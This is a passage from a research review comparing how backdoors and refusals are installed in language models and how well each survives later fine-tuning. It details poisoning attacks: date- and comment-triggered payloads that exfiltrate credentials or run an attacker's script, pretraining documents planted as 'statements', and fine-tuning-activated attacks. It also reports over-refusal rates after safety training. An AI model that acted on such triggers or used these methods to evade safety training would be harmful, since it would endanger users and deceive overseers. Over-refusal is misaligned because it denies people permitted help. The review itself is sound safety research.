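The number of examples needed is "near-constant" in the sense that it barely changes when clean data grows and everything else stays the same. It varies widely between behaviours. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that backdoors in adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) succeeded more than 90% of the time with 23 planted examples in a 1.5B model and with 15 or fewer in a 7B model.

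A more complicated behaviour took far more examples to install. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They wanted it to add an unauthorised command to its normal work once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. They did 161 training runs, varying the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

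The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour. Their share of the data showed no steady relationship with success, which agrees with Souly and colleagues, although the amount of benign data varied only fourfold. But the ratio of poisoned to benign examples did affect leakage, the appearance of the behaviour without its trigger, and so largely determined whether the model learned to limit the behaviour to triggered requests. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When they did, only 7 of 27 models had leakage that low.

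Near the threshold, the outcome also depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost identical training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A developer installing a safe behaviour with barely enough examples could not tell from the loss whether it had worked.

Dilution does weaken some kinds of learning. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how well models memorise text such as book passages, biographies and test questions. They inserted each item up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of repetitions, the 8B model trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly all tasks.

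This result may differ from the gibberish result because all 250 planted documents teach the same simple association, while each biography has its own facts to retain. That explanation is untested, and the two studies also measured learning differently. Still, *Hubble* shows that the number of examples needed is not always constant in pretraining.

### How many refusals produce general refusal

Research on refusal training has mostly reported refusals as a share of the training data, as poisoning research used to do with poisoned examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential finding by Bianchi and colleagues (2023) that when about 5% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, the model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues repeated the method with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama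 3 8B then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted about 75%.

Even fewer examples can be enough, as Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* when they fine-tuned models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. They started from pretrained models without instruction tuning, so their results are better evidence about creating refusals than experiments on finished assistants, though pretraining text may also contain refusals. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2% of the requests in each of two sets of plainly harmful prompts, but its failure rate averaged 21% across four benchmarks of prompts designed to get around refusals.

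The smallest number, a single example, comes from a repair experiment. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that already refused harmful requests, damaged them by fine-tuning on harmful examples, and then trained them for ten passes on one refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after the damage and fell to 0.0% after the repair. One example was enough whether the damage came from 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples, and the repair converged equally fast in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

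Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that different refusal examples push the weights in nearly the same few directions, so one example can replace many. They also prove that, under this and other assumptions, the number of training steps need not grow with the number of parameters. The proof covers how fast training converges on given examples, not how many examples a model needs to recognise new kinds of harm.

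The choice of example also mattered. In Llama 2 7B, a general refusal about bypassing security reduced the rate of harmful answers from 95.2% to 0.0%, but a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%, and one about financial advice only to 15.2%. The model had once refused requests in all these categories, but a poorly chosen example did not fully restore those refusals.

This is the closest safety counterpart to the constant count, but it differs in two ways. The model had already been through safety training, so fine-tuning only had to restore it, as was also true when BackdoorAlign used 11 examples and *Backdoor4Good* used 10 to 20. The model was also trained on the refusal in a separate stage after the harmful data, so the harmful examples could not dilute it.

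No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full counterpart of the poisoning experiment, which would mix a fixed number of refusals into ordinary data and increase the amount of that data by orders of magnitude. Lu and colleagues did use the same 1,000 refusals for models of different sizes, and the larger Qwen model refused more reliably than the smaller one. This is compatible with larger models not needing more refusals, but two sizes can't establish a trend.

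### What more refusals do to harmless requests

A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts, so a count of how many refusal examples are enough means little without a test of whether the model also refuses harmless prompts. The repair experiment had no such test. Like BackdoorAlign, it tested usefulness only on general abilities and ordinary tasks.

Studies that tested fine-tuned models on harmless requests that sound harmful found that the models refused many of them. Lu and colleagues' models refused more than 20%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts. Refusal spread well beyond politics, with unsafe responses on a broader set of tests falling from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the model also refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%.

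Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) test how adding difficult safety examples affects a model that already refuses, in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They collected harmful requests disguised as role play or hypothetical questions and selected the roughly 1,200 that the model answered most often. They then trained the model to respond safely to these requests, either alone or mixed with an equal number of harmless requests in the same style. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

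| Training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Refusals of harmless requests in the same style | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hard safety examples | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| The same, mixed with harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The model had largely learned to refuse requests based on their style. Training on harmless lookalikes reversed about half of the increase but made the model slightly less safe. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Its refusals of harmless lookalikes rose from 14.3% to 90.0%, then fell to 66.2%.

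Lu and colleagues give a reason for this spillover. To a first approximation, training a model to refuse prompt *x* changes its probability of refusing another prompt *x′* according to

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x),$$

where *K* measures how similarly the two prompts affect the model's weights during training. They found that *K* was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and that it hardly changed during safety training. More refusals therefore raise the refusal probability for both kinds together.

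The wording of the examples can matter as much as their number. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same 256 harmful requests with three kinds of answers. The model complied with 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the answers opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, 71% when they gave only the reason, and 80% when the reason named the specific request. Compliance with plainly harmful requests stayed at 6% or less in all three versions. Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety datasets.

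### Whether the constant count transfers

Harmful requests vary far more than a fixed trigger, which is the main reason to doubt that a constant number of refusals is enough. The experiments support a narrower version of this objection. Refusal generalises easily from a few hundred examples, and even from one topic to others. But models don't learn from a few hundred examples which requests they shouldn't refuse, or how to recognise harmful requests that are disguised in unfamiliar ways.

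*Hubble* gives reason to worry about the second problem. Its models memorised answers to test questions but mostly became no better at unseen questions of the same kind. On one test, they did worse on the memorised questions in a new format than on unseen ones. Refusal evidently generalises better than those answers did, but many correct responses to training prompts don't prove that a model understands the category.

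Backdoors and refusals both require contrasting examples. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) compared mixtures of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones to keep their backdoor from activating without its trigger. Equal numbers kept leakage at 2% or below in most of their models, but the same ratio left Gupta and colleagues with a model that refused about half of the harmless lookalikes. Because no feature separates harmful from harmless requests as perfectly as a date separates triggered from untriggered ones, the contrasting examples for refusals have to cover the boundary as well as match the refusals in number.

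Ordinary data may also dilute refusals more than a backdoor. Clean text almost never contains an attacker's trigger, but ordinary fine-tuning data is full of answered requests, which can weaken refusal even when none are harmful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on writing database queries, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 18.5%. A fixed set of refusals could therefore lose influence as the surrounding data grows, whereas 250 gibberish documents did not.

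The number of examples needed to teach a model the basic habit of refusing thus probably also stays constant as the dataset grows. The main uncertainty is the missing experiment on dataset size. The number needed to teach the model to refuse the right requests probably does not stay constant, and should depend on how many kinds of situation the model cannot yet tell apart. Researchers could test both claims by starting from a pretrained model, holding 1,000 refusals fixed while the ordinary data grows a hundredfold, and separately measuring refusals of plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

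## Experiments on what survives further fine-tuning

Poisoning research predicts that a trained behaviour should outlast later training for another purpose. The best-known results seem to confirm this for attacks but contradict it for safety. Backdoors have survived safety training, while fine-tuning on ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals. If the same training step produces both behaviours, the difference must have another cause, which could be the behaviours themselves, the later data, or tests that treat the two unequally.

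### Sleeper Agents

Much of the belief that backdoors are durable comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. They also trained a backdoor triggered by a fixed marker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

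The researchers then tried three ways of removing the backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them safely. None worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger, so similar prompts stopped setting off the behaviour but the real trigger still did. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can create a false impression of safety.

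Adversarial training can have this effect because pairing prompts that nearly match the cue with safe answers teaches the model to produce the behaviour only in response to the exact cue.

Hubinger and colleagues found the backdoors most persistent in their largest models and in models they trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The backdoors persisted even when they trained models to produce the same behavior without writing out the reasoning.

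Later studies planted different backdoors in different models, so they test how far the result generalises and are not direct replications. Their results are mixed. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaked the system prompt still worked on about 40% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning on news classification. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) also reports that harmless fine-tuning can weaken backdoors. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted during pretraining survived later training on clean data.

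### Backdoors in coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They studied a scenario in which a developer unknowingly takes a backdoored model from someone else and trains it to fix software. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sent stored credentials to an attacker.

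The developer first trained the model with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless records of agents solving programming tasks, then with 150 updates of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for resolving issues. Attack success was the share of 100 triggered situations in which the model issued the malicious command.

| Model | Before the developer's training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
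|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, even though the developer wasn't trying to remove it. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, attack success rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning in the 30B model but stayed the same in the two smaller models. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight increase in one of their reinforcement learning runs, and suggested noise or improved ability as possible causes.

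Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoor intact in these experiments because it changed the weights so little. Its peak learning rate was one hundredth of that in supervised fine-tuning, and it made a twentieth as many updates. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that reinforcement learning preserves backdoors.

How much of the backdoor survived also depended on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, whose datasets partly overlapped, the same supervised training left attack success at 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model. The largest model, at 30B, did not keep the most of its backdoor, although *Sleeper Agents* might suggest that it would. However, it is a poor test of size because planting the backdoor had already cut the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300.

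Zhan and colleagues also trained the 7B model for another 3,100 updates on the same records, which lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. They then switched a copy of the model to records it had not seen before, and after 3,100 updates attack success was 2%. Like the old records, these contained no trigger. Fresh data may erode a backdoor better than repeated data, but this experiment can't establish that, because the new records came from failed attempts at programming tasks and the old ones from successes. A comparison run that stayed on the old records was also much shorter.

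### How few examples erode refusals

Refusals can disappear much faster. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on just 10 harmful requests with harmful answers. This took five weight updates for Llama-2-7B-Chat and cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also fine-tuned both models on Dolly and on Alpaca, a similar collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the share of harmful test requests whose answers received the worst possible score, before and after fine-tuning. The starting values vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

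| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Harmless data did less damage than harmful data, even though there was far more of it. After harmless fine-tuning, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently weaker than other refusals, which may mean that the original safety data covered these topics less well. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

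One possible remedy is to mix refusals into the new data. When Qi and colleagues added them to 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. Refusals helped much less with Alpaca, where the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 refusals and was still 22.1% with 1,000, about four times its level before fine-tuning.

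Qi and colleagues think this is because the model's original safety came from reinforcement learning, which supervised examples may not fully replace. A shortage of refusals can't be the whole problem, since quadrupling their number made no difference.

### The elasticity account

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training is fragile because its dataset is so much smaller than the pretraining data. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

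Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A token to which a model gives probability *p* needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Training a model on several datasets then amounts to building one compressor for all of them. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best.

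Suppose $D_1$ is the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller safety data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of later examples. Ji and colleagues measure how badly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$ with two numbers, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, which rise as the fit gets worse. They prove that when $D_3$ grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

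The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to constant factors. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

In the first of two tests of this idea, the researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The researchers take this to mean that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. However, some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the earlier answers may have been easier to predict.

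In the second test, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data. Greater size therefore seems to make refusals easier to undo, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* it made backdoors harder to remove.

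Elasticity can't explain that contrast by itself. The theorem depends on a dataset's size, not its purpose, and backdoor data, like safety data, is tiny compared with pretraining data. A backdoor should therefore be as fragile as a refusal. That matches the coding-agent results, where harmless training removed most of the backdoor, but not those in *Sleeper Agents*. The theorem also assumes the model compresses all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a particular statistical form for the data and did not test elasticity across a model's whole training history.

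Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide modest support for elasticity in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They ranked 15,000 harmless Dolly examples by the size of their gradients, meaning how strongly each would change the model's weights, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different selections of 3,000. On a benchmark of harmful requests, attack success rose from 3.2% to 15.1% after fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, to 9.8% with random examples, and to 4.9% with those with mid-sized gradients. The examples with the largest gradients also moved the model's predictions closest to those of its pretrained version, as elasticity predicts. But the link between these gradients and the direction back to the pretrained weights was weak and appeared in different parts of different models.

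### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

If ordinary fine-tuning erodes refusals by accident, developers could try to protect whatever refusals depend on. Two methods from 2026 do this by adding a second term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original safe behaviour. The combined objective resembles the one that attackers and defenders share, except that it uses an earlier copy of the model in place of the special examples.

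*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) applies the penalty to the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a request. It identifies a small set of directions in this activity that are associated with refusal, and penalises changes along them. After standard fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 69% to 75% of requests, depending on the benchmark. With the penalty, it gave harmful answers to at most 2%. Accuracy on mathematics problems was also lower with the penalty, at 67% compared with 76% after standard fine-tuning.

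They also fine-tuned on harmless data about mathematics, medicine and general instructions. Standard fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers to between 33% and 46% across models and benchmarks, compared with 3.5% to 7% with the penalty. The penalty reduced accuracy much less than in the harmful setting. After medical training, for example, Llama answered 77.5% of medical questions correctly with the penalty and 79.2% without it.

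Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, apply the penalty to tokens instead. They compared a safety-trained model with its pretrained version and picked out the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, such as "I" and "cannot". Their method keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to the original and leaves other tokens mostly free. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 news classification examples, 250 of them harmful. With ordinary training, the rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test rose from 7% to 93%. With the penalty, it rose only to 9%, and news classification accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 91.2% under ordinary training.

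When all 5,000 examples were harmless, however, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers only from 7% to 8%. Asif and Amiri, by contrast, measured a large loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning. The studies used different data, models and training settings, so each result could be right for its own conditions.

### Comparing like with like

Backdoors appear to last longer than refusals partly because the two were tested differently. Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples directly contradict refusals by showing the model answering the kind of request it should refuse. Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors without training on the trigger. A comparable test would train a backdoored model on examples that pair its trigger with normal answers.

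In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3-8B model that they trained to use software tools. In 40 runs, they trained it to behave normally when a known trigger was present. The malicious action disappeared in 37 runs and appeared on only 1% to 2% of triggered requests in the other three. The next table compares these results with the others.

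| Later training | Effect on backdoors | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the behaviour directly | Attack success falls to 2% or less (Huang and colleagues) | Harmful answers rise to 50% or 89% after 10 examples (Qi and colleagues) |
| Has another purpose | Attack success falls from 100% to between 7% and 20% (Zhan and colleagues) | Harmful answers rise to between 8% and 46% (Qi and colleagues, Asif and Amiri, Wang and colleagues) |

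Within each row, backdoors have no apparent advantage over refusals. Training that directly contradicts either behaviour removes it. Under harmless training, refusals in these experiments lasted better than the backdoors in coding agents. The studies in the second row used different amounts of training and different measures of success, so they can't settle which behaviour is more durable. But comparing *Sleeper Agents* with harmful fine-tuning is poor evidence of a basic asymmetry.

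### Whether rare cues explain durability

Some backdoors survive a great deal of later training, while fine-tuning on harmless data can damage refusals. A common explanation is that later data almost never contains the attacker's cue, so the model is rarely trained to respond to the cue differently. Refusals, in contrast, occur in ordinary conversations between a user and an assistant, which make up nearly all later data.

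An approximation that Zhan and colleagues use makes this explanation testable. Let $\mathcal{L}_b$ be the loss on the trained behaviour, which is low when the behaviour is strong. After one small update on later data,

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, G_b^{\top} G_c,$$

where η is the learning rate, $G_b$ is the gradient of the loss on the behaviour and $G_c$ is the gradient of the loss on the later data. The product $G_b^{\top} G_c$ is positive when the update strengthens the behaviour and negative when it weakens it. If rare cues protect backdoors, the product should be close to zero for a backdoor and negative for refusals.

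Huang and colleagues planted one backdoor in a model, then trained it on a second with a different trigger and payload. Across their experiments, the new training erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest survived in full or in part, or their triggers now set off the new payload. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, no original backdoor survived intact. Later training data was therefore more destructive when its trigger resembled the original one.

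Further fine-tuning may weaken refusals so easily because they depend on how an answer begins. Many of the 50 tokens that Wang and colleagues identified are words that open a refusal. When they raised the probability of these 50 tokens in a pretrained model, its rate of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the probability of random tokens had no such effect. Every later fine-tuning example also trains the opening of an answer, and in ordinary data that opening is almost never a refusal. Bach and colleagues similarly found that the harmless examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, whose required format differed from the model's normal answers.

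Other results count against the idea that a behaviour survives further fine-tuning because its cue is rare in the new data. Harmful requests are rare in harmless datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, yet training on these datasets weakens refusals. Rarity could still explain the survival of other behaviours only if ordinary requests affect the model's weights in much the same way as harmful ones, but then survival would depend on how similar those effects are rather than on how rare the cue is.

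The coding agents are harder to explain, because training on harmless records removed most of the backdoor even though those records never contained the trigger. Before the developer's training began, Zhan and colleagues measured a scaled version of the product $G_b^{\top} G_c$ on harmless records. It was negative at all three model sizes (−0.121 for the 3B model, −0.079 for the 7B and −0.135 for the 30B), which suggests that training on records without the trigger would weaken the backdoor from the start. A likely reason is that the trigger appeared in the middle of normal programming sessions. Training on normal commands in similar sessions makes those commands more likely, even in a session that contains the trigger.

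Huang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to stop responding to the second, known trigger. This usually removed the original backdoor too, even though its trigger was absent from the training. The original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs in which the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs in which it learned to point out the trigger and decline. In models with two to four backdoors planted together, training against one removed another in 52 of 60 cases. Having a rare trigger did little to protect a backdoor from removal here, perhaps because the backdoors shared a learned behavior of switching from the user's task to a malicious action.

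Two results suggest that neither the rarity of the cue nor the context of the later data decides the outcome alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on news classification left refusals almost unchanged, even though the task uses the ordinary assistant setting and requires short answers. In *Backdoor4Good*, refusals faded more than other behaviours in some models, although all the behaviours had the same kind of trigger, so the payload must have mattered too.

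A better explanation is that a behaviour lasts when later training doesn't change the parts of the model that produce it. A rare cue helps the behaviour last if it makes the model process triggered inputs very differently from others, but not if the rest of the situation is familiar. This explanation also fits the overlap that Lu and colleagues measured between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

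None of these studies separates the effect of the cue from that of the payload, but an experiment could. Researchers would train four copies of one model, each on a different behaviour: refusal with a rare trigger, refusal across a common topic, harmful compliance with a rare trigger, and harmful compliance across a common topic. They would use the same number of examples for each and train until all four behaviours were equally strong, because Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors that started stronger generally survived better. They would then fine-tune every copy on the same harmless data, with the same number of updates and the same learning rate.

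If rare cues protect behaviour, both behaviours should last longer with a rare trigger. If elasticity dominates, harmful compliance should last longer with either kind of cue, because a pretrained model already tends to continue a harmful request instead of refusing it. Further runs could vary how often the later data includes the topic or the trigger in harmless contexts, to test whether a behaviour erodes only when its cue appears or whether similar situations are enough.

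### Training that anticipates later fine-tuning

A developer can try to make a behaviour last by simulating later fine-tuning during training. Qi and colleagues mention early work of this kind, which made small models harder to fine-tune for harmful tasks. Tamirisa and colleagues developed the idea for larger models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), with a method called TAR. TAR is meant for models whose weights anyone can download, so the developer cannot control what others do with them.

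Attackers can use the same idea. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) created models that behave well when released but turn harmful after a user fine-tunes them on the user's own harmless data. The trigger is the fine-tuning itself rather than a cue in the input, so testing the released model does not set off the harmful behavior.

In general terms, both methods solve a nested problem:

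$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{later}}\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta, D)\big)\Big]$$

Here FT(θ, *D*) denotes the model's weights after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. In the inner step, the trainer simulates a short fine-tuning run, and in the outer step, it adjusts the original weights so that the model does well by one standard before that run and by another after it. The two methods define the terms differently.

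| | Tamper-resistant safeguards | Fine-tuning-activated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal before later fine-tuning | The model is useful and safe | The model is useful and appears safe |
| Simulated fine-tuning | An attacker's harmful data | A customer's ordinary data |
| Goal after later fine-tuning | The safeguard still works | The harmful behaviour appears |

The defender wants later training to change nothing important, while the attacker wants it to cause a particular change. An attacker who targets ordinary customers needs the behaviour to appear under common ways of fine-tuning, and Gloaguen and colleagues report that it does under several, including instruction tuning and preference training. The defender has the harder task because a tamper-resistant safeguard has to withstand people who can keep changing their approach until something works. The fine-tuning simulated while training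 the safeguard covers only the kinds that the developer thought to include.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues later found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that modest changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat them.

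## Experiments with documents planted in pretraining

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained models on inputs paired with the answers they wanted. A model can also learn a behaviour from text that only states a rule. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. Suppose many documents mention that a certain company's assistant always answers in verse. Training a model to predict the next token in these documents makes it more likely to produce verse wherever it is writing that assistant's words. Once fine-tuning has turned the model into that assistant, it may answer in verse, although no training dialogue contained any.

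Attackers and developers now both use language models to write such text in bulk. These synthetic documents, such as news articles, reports and forum posts, state or illustrate how a model behaves. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* bases the design of its attack on earlier work at Anthropic that used synthetic documents to change a model's beliefs.

### A backdoor stated as a fact

The attacker in that study can only publish text on the web, and wants to control an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The researchers pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker could change the script later without altering the model.

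The researchers compared two kinds of document, demonstrations and statements. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Statements were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as a note attached to a code change, that presented the link between trigger and command as fact. The researchers also used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

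Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The table gives attack success after all three stages for models trained on statements. "Any of 32" is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, and "single" is the share of all attempts that did.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single |
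|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The study's headline figure of 92.7% is therefore the success rate when an attacker gets 32 tries at each prompt. On a single try, the largest model ran the command about half the time, with rates from 37.2% to 61.8% across three training runs. Counting any success in 32 tries is reasonable because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. With the rare string, if every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The measured rate was 10.5%, which means the successes were clustered on a small group of prompts.

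Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models trained on the same planted documents, so differences in data can't explain the trend. But success varied a lot between runs of the same size. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7B model's success in 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Larger models may well be more vulnerable, but results from three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

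The backdoor in the 4B model was stable once it appeared. With 32 tries, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It is harder to say how much supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, because there is no earlier measurement in the agent's conversation format. The pretrained models had not yet learned that format, and attack success averaged only 30.2%. Fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format and so brought the backdoor out. The two later stages were also gentle, since preference training used a learning rate one fortieth of that in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks.

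Leakage was very low. After post-training, the models trained on statements produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

### Why statements worked better than demonstrations

Demonstrations were much weaker. In the 4B model, they gave 3.2% success in 32 tries with the file path and almost none with the rare string. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, which later chat training can overwrite, while statements teach a belief that the model can act on in new settings. Clean training teaches the agent to use its tools but does not correct the belief.

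The format of the documents offers a simpler explanation. The demonstrations used 32 public chat formats but not the finished agent's, because a real attacker would not know it. The statements had no chat format, so this mismatch did not arise. They were also written in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations. The experiment did not separate these differences from the distinction between beliefs and responses.

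*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the belief account some support. The researchers rewrote documents about the intended character of Anthropic's model Claude as questions and answers, and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on the documents recalled facts better and made up less. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour. The researchers think a model mostly learns facts from documents and learns from chat how to use them. These findings concern what a model knows, though, and a model can know a rule without following it.

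Stating a rule also took many more documents than the 250 that had been enough to make models write gibberish in response to a trigger. At 0.1%, the planted text came to about 500,000 documents. In five runs with 250 documents, the agent never produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, one 4B model produced it at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The researchers count this as a backdoor that persists, but it is barely usable and comes from a single run.

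### Documents about good and bad AIs

Pretraining text already contains much about AI, including fiction and research in which AIs deceive people or seize power. In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" to the worry that models learn from this text to behave the same way. Turner warned in the essay's title that such data "might be poisoning our AI models". The proposed mechanism is the same as in the agent attack, but this is not data poisoning in the usual sense because nobody plants the text to harm a model.

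*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether text about misaligned AIs makes models behave badly and whether text about well-behaved AIs makes them behave well. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. In one version, they filtered out nearly all of it. In others, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of all tokens. In these documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation makes either a safe or a misaligned choice, and the text explains why.

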